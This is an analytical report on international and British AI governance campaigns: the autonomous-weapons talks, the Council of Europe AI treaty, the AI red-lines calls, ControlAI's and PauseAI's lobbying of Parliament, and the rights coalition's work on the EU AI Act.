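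A vote in the First Committee commits a government to very little, and fewer countries have gone further. About 100 wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 countries, 66 of them members of the convention, that had said in the convention's talks they were ready to negotiate. The coalition could probably rely on only some of those 70 to start a separate treaty. By comparison, 89 countries adopted the landmine treaty.

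### The November 2026 review conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told a United Nations (2026) meeting. The report set out elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether the instrument should be binding. In Human Rights Watch's view (*UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing*, 2026), other delegates had weakened the text considerably, but it still allowed for governments to begin negotiations in November.

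Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed to do that at the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. They were the closest the coalition had to the group of states that championed the landmine ban. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. According to InfoCom, diplomats told reporters that some formal sessions had been cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words.

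The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. If they recommend one in 2028, the members must again agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States could still block it.

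Officials and campaigners judged the result differently. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement remained possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign that won the nuclear ban treaty, told the Associated Press that governments were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

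The coalition still has reasons to stay in the forum. Governments that oppose a treaty have helped write its possible elements, and other countries could use that text elsewhere. A treaty without Russia or the United States would also leave out some of the most important armies that hold the weapons the coalition wants to regulate. But the forum has no binding deadline, and activists say some armies have already used drones that can choose and strike targets by themselves.

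InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare a process outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots had been moving in that direction, and after the 2025 General Assembly vote it asked states to begin negotiations immediately "with all those who are willing". Having such a process ready before 2028 would help, because governments that expect the others to leave have more reason to compromise. If they don't, the others can start work sooner.

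### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, agreed a binding treaty on AI. The United States took part in the negotiations, and the treaty leaves out much of what campaigners wanted.

Civil society groups had observer seats on the committee responsible for the treaty. In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a group open only to governments that might join the treaty. Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the change because it did not want outsiders to know its negotiating positions. The observers could still attend the full committee but not the drafting meetings, so they could not warn colleagues at home about wavering governments the way landmine campaigners had in Oslo.

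Early in 2024 more than 90 organisations signed an open letter asking negotiators not to give private companies and national security agencies broad exemptions. The Council adopted the convention that May and opened it for signature in September. Its scope is set out in Article 3:

- Public authorities, and companies acting for them, have to follow the convention's rules.
- For all other companies, each government chooses between applying those rules and taking "other appropriate measures".
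- Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although these must still comply with international law. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
- Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The letter's signatories lost on national security but did better on companies. Some negotiators had wanted to leave the private sector out of the treaty entirely, but governments that join must at least address the risks companies create. The letter may have helped, though the European Union was also pressing to include companies.

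The research exemption matters most for frontier AI. A company could train a dangerous model and keep it in the laboratory, and the convention would apply only if the testing threatened people's rights. The rights groups had other priorities, such as police surveillance and discrimination by companies, so AI safety campaigners cannot assume that a human rights treaty will cover their concerns.

The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the treaty in September 2024. Signing didn't make them parties to it, and American policy soon changed. In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to regulate AI, El Cronista reports. The negotiators had accepted a weaker text partly to keep the United States involved, but Trump is unlikely to ratify it.

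### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, what people must never use it for, and how to enforce those limits. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it at the UN on 22 September 2025. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed. The signatories included ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The organisers included the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a think tank.

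The press release for the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) says that AI crosses borders, so national rules cannot manage it and an international agreement is necessary. The call leaves most of the work, including the choice of red lines, to governments. Not having to agree on a list made the call easier to sign for supporters with different concerns, such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment.

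The Red Lines organisers had fifteen months to meet the deadline. The Ottawa process took fourteen months, but it began with a single agreed ban and a government willing to host it. The organisers had neither a draft treaty nor a government publicly committed to hosting negotiations, so the deadline would have been ambitious even if every leading state had been willing.

A year later, on 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, which brings diplomats and AI experts together, published a narrower demand. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, until developers can do it safely. AI companies already set their own limits and judge their own compliance. The statement proposes that governments use those limits as the starting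 point for a common threshold, which an independent party would verify.

The signatories also want governments to:

- create an authority that can require developers to demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including those they use only internally
- let auditors, rather than companies, decide what to test and publish what they find
- require companies to report serious incidents, and prepare an international response that includes ways of shutting systems down.

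These proposals are much more useful to negotiators than the original call. Starting from the companies' own limits is clever, because a developer cannot easily call a limit impossible to meet after publishing it. But companies may have set loose limits, and they could loosen them further before governments made them binding. The statement also does not explain how an inspector would measure self-improvement.

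The statement had far less support than the Red Lines call. Twenty-two organisations and nine individuals had signed it by 28 September. Most of the organisations already worked on AI, and none was a trade union, church or large human rights group. Four days is a short time to collect signatures, and groups that don't specialise in AI may find self-improvement too technical. Even so, a foreign minister would probably see the statement more as expert advice than as a sign of broad public demand.

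The aim has some influential supporters. Nobel laureates meeting in Rome in July called for preventing fully automated AI self-improvement unless there are means to monitor and halt it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, also asked companies to limit such self-improvement.

### How far governments have moved

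Governments had not agreed on any international red lines for frontier AI by late November 2026 and were very unlikely to do so before the deadline. They had begun to discuss testing and oversight more seriously.

The biggest step came on 21 September, when Finland and Norway published an appeal they had initiated, in which 22 leaders called for an international institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members only to "explore creating" that institution, which could also verify compliance. It asks governments for common standards and companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing". A company cannot make testing mandatory for its competitors, so this request requires a law, which the leaders did not promise. They also did not mention recursive self-improvement.

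The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing from the original list, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The signatories included Canada, Germany, Singapore, Kenya and the president of the European Commission. More leaders soon joined, bringing the total on the September statement to over 27. On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Finland and Norway may become the champions the Red Lines organisers lacked.

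In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the appeal on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted immediate pressure on companies to limit AI self-improvement. He also asked governments to invest in technology for checking how AI hardware is used, so that the United States and China could verify a future agreement.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, doubted that a global agreement was worth the time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiations would take years while companies carried on. He would rather have the EU and the United States enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences and fines in the billions. The autonomous weapons talks support his view of how long negotiations take. But enforcing existing laws, like banning an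 outcome, would mostly take effect only after the harm.

France brought companies into the discussion on 9 November. Seven of them, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a text supporting independent evaluations and ways to interrupt models. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), so the commitments are voluntary. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that countries could monitor models in different ways, which would make it harder to agree on a common threshold.

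| What the Red Lines organisers have asked for | What governments had done by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agreed red lines by the end of 2026 | None agreed |
| A verified limit on recursive self-improvement | Not mentioned in the leaders' appeal |
| Independent testing | Requested in the leaders' appeal; seven companies made voluntary commitments in Paris |
| An authority able to verify compliance | Leaders agreed to "explore" an international institution |

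UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in September that there was no time to prepare an AI summit for that month's General Assembly, but that a serious one would make sense "at the right moment", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. He leaves office at the end of the year. Britain plans to make AI a priority when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes both the United States and China and also works by consensus.

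## How AI safety groups reach legislators

ControlAI and PauseAI both work in Britain and want to stop anyone building superintelligence, but they approach politicians differently. ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers one at a time and ask them to sign a statement. PauseAI organises volunteers, because its leaders think a politician who hears only from experts will agree and then do nothing. ControlAI has achieved more so far, including an amendment and a bill in Parliament, though the government has backed neither.

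ControlAI is a single organisation with a list of signatories, and PauseAI is a federation of national chapters under one name, so neither is a coalition. But any coalition also has to reach lawmakers, and it can do so by briefing them, organising their voters or both.

### One briefing at a time

In December 2024 ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians it had never met. About three people did this work, out of a staff of nine to fifteen. According to lgonza and a co-author, the staff first contact politicians, then brief them on extinction risk, usually one at a time, and then ask for a signature. They encourage those who sign to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament, for example by calling a debate or proposing an amendment.

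The short statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies think "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then distinguishes specialised AI, which helps growth, science and public services, from superintelligent systems, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

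An MP can sign the statement without predicting extinction, since its first sentence only reports other people's views. Signing is easier still for Labour MPs, because they are asking their own government to do what it promised. The statement does not specify what the regulation should require, and it does not mention a ban.

By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, ControlAI's campaign had 125 signatories. Ninety-three sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. When staff met a politician who did not already support the campaign, the politician signed about 48.5 percent of the time.

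That rate applies only to politicians who accepted a meeting, and they were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the invitation. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a different unconvinced politician, the rate would give only about 78 signatures, so more than 40 people must have signed some other way, for instance by email or before their meeting began.

ControlAI has started to use the same method elsewhere. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and several hearings followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as aides in more than 90 offices, over a similar period.

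### The kill switch amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher from Leeds, has gone through every step of ControlAI's sequence. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), he complained that the government had still not introduced an AI bill and proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax urged the government to prevent superintelligence on British soil and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes debates. On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament).

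On 18 March Sobel tabled the shutdown amendment described earlier, as new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help. According to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a minister could use these "last-resort powers" only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

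- something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the result posed a catastrophic risk to infrastructure, national security or human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and a data centre's operator could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation. Data centres would also have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises may be the most useful requirement, because a shutdown order is of little use if nobody has practised carrying it out.

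The clause covers less than its supporters suggest. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, said the clause would be useful if somebody was developing superintelligence in Britain (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). But it applies only to emergencies involving an AI system "used or deployed" by a data centre, and it defines such a system as one available to many people in the UK or to essential services. On a plain reading, an unreleased model in a company's laboratory would not qualify. Something would also have to go wrong before the minister could act.

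ControlAI writes in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. The relevant wording appears only in a list of subjects that the government would have to report on every six months. It describes a wider class of dangerous systems, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'", so it would not settle what a ban covered.

Eleven other MPs sponsored NC12: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and an independent. They included George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister, and John McDonnell from the Labour left. The group was varied for its size, but the government did not endorse the clause.

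Parliament carried the cyber bill into its new session and brought it back on 14 May, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs debated NC12 on 16 June alongside many other proposals, including ones on food supply, local councils and foreign suppliers. Hansard (2026), the official record, shows Sobel presented the clause mainly as a cybersecurity measure. He cited the 2024 ransomware attack on the NHS supplier Synnovis, which disrupted over 11,000 outpatient appointments, and compared the new power with those in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The comparison probably made the idea sound more familiar to colleagues who had never thought about superintelligence.

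In July Sobel urged the Lords to take up his amendment in the autumn, which implies that MPs had not added it to the bill. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the bill was in committee in the Lords by early September. Peers who support ControlAI therefore had another chance to propose the shutdown power. If the Lords added it to the bill, the Commons would still have to agree.

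### A bill to prohibit superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI wrote with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK and let the government monitor and restrict its precursors. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and ministers would have to seek an international ban.

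Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI's definition of superintelligence in the bill covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The definition is technically neutral and doesn't compare AI with human ability, so it needs no list of cognitive tasks. It may also be broader than the bill's title suggests. An AI hacking tool that could disable police communications might meet the definition even if it were very poor at most other work. Developers would need guidance on how to test for such a capability before they built it.

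The government said it would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill is therefore very unlikely to pass, because private members' bills, which backbenchers introduce, rarely do so without government support and parliamentary time. Ministers had also shown little sign of wanting a general AI law. When peers asked about one in July, the minister mentioned a "regulation for growth" bill and the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests models (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

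ControlAI quickly found more support. That September an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone. Three days later, more than 70 parliamentarians publicly asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill, according to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. That is the campaign's own count, and it is well short of the 125 who had signed the looser statement by May. A drop is to be expected, since the earlier statement was a general call for regulation and the 70 were backing the text of a specific ban.

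### The comparison with eight campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether its 125 signatures in sixteen months was impressive. They chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns that varied in size, method and subject, then collected figures for recruitment, staff and each campaign's starting advantages.

The authors disclose their conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff, and they recommend that donors give ControlAI more money. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft.

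| Campaign and launch | Supporters and period | Full-time parliamentary staff | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians in 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement for binding AI regulation |
| Zero Hour, 2020 | 246 parliamentarians in 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge, 2011 | 87 MPs in a year | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
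| Conservative Environment Network, 2010 | More than 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 3–5 | Joined a group with broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, 2022 | About 50 in 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | Signed letters against net zero policies |
| PSC Councillor Pledge, 2025 | 1,152 councillors in 2 months | 1–3 | Signed an online pledge on Palestine |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote, 2023 | 223,737 voters in a year | Unknown | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind |
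| Results UK, 1986 | More than 375 in 40 years | 6–8 | Joined cross-party parliamentary groups |
| The Big Ask, 2005 | 412 MPs; period given as 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed an early day motion |

The last column shows why nobody should rank the campaigns by signatures alone. An MP risks almost nothing by joining a parliamentary group on global health, but demanding a referendum that the party leadership opposes can damage a career. To try to allow for this, the paper rates how much each campaign asked of its supporters, and it puts ControlAI's statement in the highest category, level with Zero Hour's named bill. That rating seems high for a statement that doesn't specify what the law should do.

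ControlAI's recruitment rate falls to about three a month if only MPs are counted. Its total also includes 32 members of devolved legislatures and about 46 peers, none of whom can vote in the House of Commons. Zero Hour also averaged about three MPs a month, over a much longer period, and the People's Pledge averaged about seven. The Big Ask was faster than the table suggests, because the 3.5 years listed there run until the Climate Change Act became law. It gathered all its signatures within about eighteen months, or roughly 23 a month, though with a much larger staff.

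There is a good case that ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge, which campaigned for an EU referendum. ControlAI knew nobody in Parliament, and when it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk. Before the People's Pledge existed, 61 percent of the public already supported a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days. ControlAI's small team did well to win over about 7 percent of the House of Commons to an unfamiliar cause.

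### Does fast recruitment lead to a law?

Only four of the nine campaigns in the table asked national lawmakers to support a specific new decision by Parliament. Parliament made the decisions sought by the two that recruited MPs fastest, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge. The other two, Zero Hour and ControlAI, have not obtained a law, although 192 MPs supported Zero Hour's bill, far more than have supported ControlAI's campaign.

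Four cases are far too few to establish that the apparent link between speed and success is real, and something else probably caused both. Eighty-one Conservative MPs defied their party to vote for a referendum in October 2011, so the People's Pledge was recruiting MPs who were already close to rebellion. The Big Ask got its promise of legislation only once the parties were competing over climate change. In both cases ministers could see from the signatures that a policy was popular with MPs, and they acted when they also saw a political danger in refusing.

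ControlAI's signatures could become valuable in the same way if the government needed a policy quickly after an accident, because they would show which MPs might support it. Until then, Lorenz's research on the US Congress suggests that the range of parties among the signatories should help more than the rate at which they signed.

Another limit is that a group can lose many of its supporters in an election. The Conservative Environment Network's membership fell from more than 130 to 49 at the 2024 election because all its members belonged to the party that lost. ControlAI's cross-party support protects it from a collapse on that scale, but it will still have to brief many new MPs after every election.

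### Who meets ministers

In Britain the government controls most of the time available for legislation, so a campaign with many backbench supporters may still need a minister's agreement. lgonza and a co-author counted 530 recorded ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one, though the count may not include its briefing of the prime minister's office.

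The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, accounted for 314 of the meetings, or about five a week. The authors put the ratio of industry to other voices there at 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department's ministers, while everybody outside the industry had 28 between them. (These figures do not fit together exactly, since 28 meetings at that ratio would imply about 244 with industry. The authors may have classified some organisations differently in different rows.)

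Companies had many reasons to see ministers, including investment, jobs and public contracts, and the meeting totals do not show how often they discussed safety rules. ControlAI had only one meeting partly because it chose to concentrate on Parliament. The count also excludes special advisers, informal contact and MPs' own meetings. The imbalance is still large enough to matter, because a minister who hears from industry several times a week will know its objections to a bill in detail but may know the case for the bill only from a letter.

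### PauseAI's volunteers and rules

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma started recruiting people through an online chat server. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries and had spent less than $600,000 in three years, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes runs the international organisation, and the two were writing to persuade donors. They warned that PauseAI would run out of money in October 2026.

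PauseAI asks for a pause in developing advanced general-purpose AI, which would eventually rest on a binding international treaty. Its leaders leave most of the drafting to policy organisations. They think a pause needs public support, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major countries, a workable technical plan, and people ready to act when a sudden event makes change possible. PauseAI tries to build the public support and political will, and to have people ready to act. Its leaders think groups such as ControlAI do a different job that PauseAI's work makes easier.

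Each national PauseAI chapter can adapt to its own country but must accept a charter and a code of conduct. The international team licenses the name and can withdraw it from a chapter that departs from the mission. Until recently, about twenty people shared the leadership, and different people came to each meeting. A small paid executive team now runs the organisation and answers to a board. PauseAI US is separate and has its own leaders.

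Chapters grow by training people who then train others. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants and to have organised before. The finding is a good reason to recruit through friends, though it doesn't show that the recruits will change a legislator's mind.

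PauseAI held its first training conference in London in 2025. Dozens of volunteers practised advocacy, learned about the technical side of AI regulation, handed out leaflets and held a protest. PauseAI US held a similar event in Washington in 2026, where volunteers rehearsed their arguments and then met congressional staff. They asked first for a treaty and public statements about extinction risk, and more modestly for offices to support a bipartisan bill on evaluating AI risks.

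Both organisations insist on nonviolence, and the Washington training told volunteers to follow the law strictly. PauseAI's leaders say they will publicly dissociate themselves from anyone who advocates violence. PauseAI holds protests to show that ordinary people are worried, while Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Lawful protests are easier to ignore, but keeping to the law makes it easier for an MP to meet a chapter.

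### From a letter to a march

PauseAI's British chapter has also lobbied politicians. In a 2025 open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, it accused the company of breaking its voluntary safety commitments. Sixty policymakers signed the letter. The chapter also helped organise a Commons debate on AI safety that December and worked on the same cyber bill as Sobel. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, existing systems for managing incidents do not adequately cover the ways AI can fail. PauseAI and ControlAI therefore differ in emphasis, with PauseAI briefing politicians when it can and ControlAI giving the public tools for writing to them.

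On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and other groups marched past AI companies' offices in London. Da Rui and Fournes put attendance at 300 and call the march the largest AI safety protest so far. The organisers included Pull the Plug, which campaigns about the harm AI already does. People worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe have often seen each other as a distraction, so a joint march was an achievement.

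The marchers wanted stronger safeguards and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). They also asked the government to support citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out the assemblies' decisions. If an assembly decided against a pause, the organisers would have to choose between two of their own demands. That was a reasonable risk for a march, but a longer-lasting coalition would need to resolve the conflict.

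### Do lawmakers lack a constituency?

Da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians who privately accept the danger from AI have no voters who will reward them for acting on it. They imagine a ControlAI expert giving an excellent briefing to a member of the European Parliament. She is convinced but does nothing, because acting would annoy a growing industry and put her ahead of her colleagues, and her constituents never mention the subject.

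Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, spoke with campaigners at a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026. She agreed with them but said she needed more public support. This is evidence from only one conversation, and politicians may also say this to end a meeting politely.

ControlAI's results are evidence against a strong version of the claim. Nearly half the unconvinced politicians it met signed without much pressure from voters. Its British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and their co-author credit these with only five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. By their figures, about 485 people wrote to their MPs for every signature the Big Ask collected.

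But ControlAI's emails were a weak test of whether writing to MPs works. Spread evenly over 650 constituencies, 10,000 emails would be about 15 for each MP, and the Big Ask's local groups tried to send each one far more than that. The emails suggest that a small number of messages to each MP achieves little, but they don't show what would happen if 200 people in one constituency wrote.

Campaigns also need politicians to do more than sign a statement. Twelve MPs, including Sobel, put their names to NC12. Even if all twelve had already signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the roughly 46 MPs who had signed it by May. Some of the other signatories may not have been asked to support the clause, or may have disliked it. Still, this drop would be expected if many MPs agreed with ControlAI but saw little benefit in doing more.

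Greenpeace's experience suggests that public support does not automatically lead to political commitments. Its volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors and collected over 200,000 pledges from voters, but sent candidates only about 10,000 emails. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments restricted human cloning without a strong constituency demanding it, but argue that companies and states have far stronger reasons to pursue AI than they had to pursue cloning. This is plausible, since few governments expected cloning to make them richer.

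They also rely on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. PauseAI can claim some unity and commitment, but its numbers are small. If all 300 London marchers had lived in one constituency, they could have made a considerable impression on its MP, but spread across the country they amount to fewer than one marcher for every two MPs.

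A campaign could test the claim quite cheaply by briefing 100 similar MPs, choosing half of them at random, and organising a couple of hundred voters in each of those constituencies. If the chosen MPs were then more likely than the others to sponsor amendments or press ministers, PauseAI would have good evidence that organising voters helps. On current evidence, briefings seem to be enough to get a signature, and voters probably matter more for the more demanding steps that follow.

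### How the two groups answer the six questions

| | ControlAI | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Politicians from several parties, but no wide alliance of organisations behind them | Volunteers in many countries, with some partners for particular events |
| What does it demand? | A complete draft bill since September 2026, though its definition needs testing | A clear demand for a pause, with the legal detail left to others |
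| How does it decide, and who pays? | Staff can act quickly, but signatories have no evident say over the next demand | Clear rules for chapters, but very little money |
| How does it reach lawmakers? | Very well in Parliament, hardly at all among ministers | Some direct lobbying, but no constituency yet large enough to worry many MPs |
| Which forum does it use? | National parliaments first, as a route to an international ban | A global treaty, with no government offering to host negotiations |
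| What opening does it have? | It used Coxon's resignation within three days | It wants to be ready for a sudden surge of support, but has not yet had to manage one |

ControlAI is strongest in what it demands and in reaching lawmakers. PauseAI is strongest in how it governs itself, because it has decided in advance who may use its name and what happens when a chapter breaks the rules. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had no such rules when it won the Nobel Peace Prize.

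ControlAI and PauseAI still largely lack the backing of large membership organisations. A minister who refuses ControlAI's bill disappoints some backbenchers, and one who ignores PauseAI disappoints a few hundred committed people. Neither yet loses the goodwill of a large union, a church or a business federation. These organisations have members in every constituency and other dealings with the government.

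## Rights groups and the EU AI Act

The alliance around European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, had the wide membership that ControlAI and PauseAI lack. It also had a law to influence once the European Commission proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021. Over three years the alliance won partial bans on some kinds of surveillance and a duty to assess AI's effects on people's rights, but got almost nothing it wanted on migration and national security. In 2026 the EU postponed the assessments and most other duties on high-risk systems before they took effect.

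The Commission's draft banned a few uses of AI and placed duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring and education. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopted a position. They then negotiated a common text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

### Demands written like amendments

Ten organisations, including EDRi, Access Now and the European Disability Forum, drafted a joint statement on the proposal and published it on 30 November 2021. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) says that EDRi and 119 other organisations backed the statement, but the full text, in Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), refers to 114. The signatories included a couriers' union, anti-racism networks, groups for migrants, sex workers and people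 with disabilities, and the Future of Life Institute. The list appears to have had no business associations or conservative groups, so it was politically narrower than that of the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

The signatories set nine goals and named the articles they wanted to change, so a member of Parliament could easily turn their demands into amendments. For example, Article 5 of the draft banned police from using live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition cameras, in public places, but with broad exceptions. The signatories wanted to extend the ban to everyone and to recorded footage, and to remove the exceptions.

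They called the text a "baseline agreement" and left each organisation free to ask for more. A disability group could therefore sign without giving up its more detailed position, which probably made the bargaining much easier.

### Who did what

Access Now and EDRi coordinated the coalition, and other organisations concentrated on the subjects they knew best. The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023), which summarises what grant recipients told their funder, gives examples:

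- PICUM, a network that supports undocumented migrants, worked on border technology. With EDRi and others it enlisted 200 organisations and academics in a campaign called #ProtectNotSurveil.
- ANEC, which represents consumers in the bodies that write technical standards, trained other groups to take part in them.
- The Polish foundation Panoptykon pressed for a right to complain about AI systems and worked with the Polish media.
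- The Irish Council for Civil Liberties hired a technology specialist, who found technical errors in the Commission's instructions to the standards bodies.

The coalition's broad membership helped it respond when technology companies claimed that emotion recognition software was useful for autistic people. Access Now and EDRi, both digital rights groups, asked the European Disability Forum and the European Council of Autistic People about the claim, and both doubted it. The coalition could then answer with the views of the people the companies said they were helping, which Access Now and EDRi could not have done alone.

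In June 2023 Parliament voted for much of what the coalition wanted. Its position included bans on predictive policing, live biometric identification in public, most later identification from recordings, and emotion recognition by police and border authorities. But EDRi's Sarah Chander reported in *European Parliament on AI Act* that Parliament refused to include a right to an explanation for decisions by all AI systems or to let public-interest organisations bring complaints.

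EDRi told the fund that "without this coalition there wouldn't be any of the achievements", but grant recipients have an obvious reason to say so. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, publicly recognised the role of two campaigns against facial recognition. His statement is better evidence, although it also comes from the fund's report.

### What survived the final negotiations

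In July 2023, 150 organisations asked the negotiators to put people's rights first, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people's rights* (2023). They had much less access from then on. Groups told the fund that the Council was opaque and closed to them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a coalition member, complains in *Packed with loopholes* that police and security services had great influence. The last negotiating session, in December, lasted 36 hours.

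The coalition assessed the result in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). None of the coalition's five main demands was fully met.

| | What the coalition asked for | What the Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric surveillance | Ban remote identification in public by anyone, live or from recordings | Bans live use by police, with three exceptions; permits use on recordings | Partly won |
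| Predictive policing | Ban police and courts from using AI to predict crimes | Bans predictions about a person only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly won |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments | Require one before anyone uses a high-risk system, and publish it | Requires many users to list the risks, with no explicit duty to prevent them | Partly won |
| Migration | Ban profiling that restricts the right to asylum; cover the EU's large databases | Has no ban that meaningfully applies to migration; exempts the databases until 2030 | Lost |
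| National security | By 2023, judge each exemption case by case | Leaves out AI used solely for national security | Lost |

Most of the gaps concern the police, borders and security. For instance, the Act bars employers and schools from using emotion recognition but allows police and migration authorities to use it, even though Parliament had voted to prohibit this. Legal scholar Francesca Palmiotto traced the Act's drafts in *The AI Act Roller Coaster* and found that Parliament generally succeeded in adding safeguards during the trilogues. But the Council had the most influence over law enforcement, migration and national security, where governments were reluctant to give up authority to the EU. A coalition whose allies are mainly in Parliament will therefore tend to lose on these subjects.

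The coalition's 2021 demands did not include national security, perhaps because the Commission's draft had exempted only military uses. By September 2023 the coalition was opposing the addition of a blanket national security exemption, and Amnesty International (2023) published the coalition's letter asking for case-by-case decisions instead.

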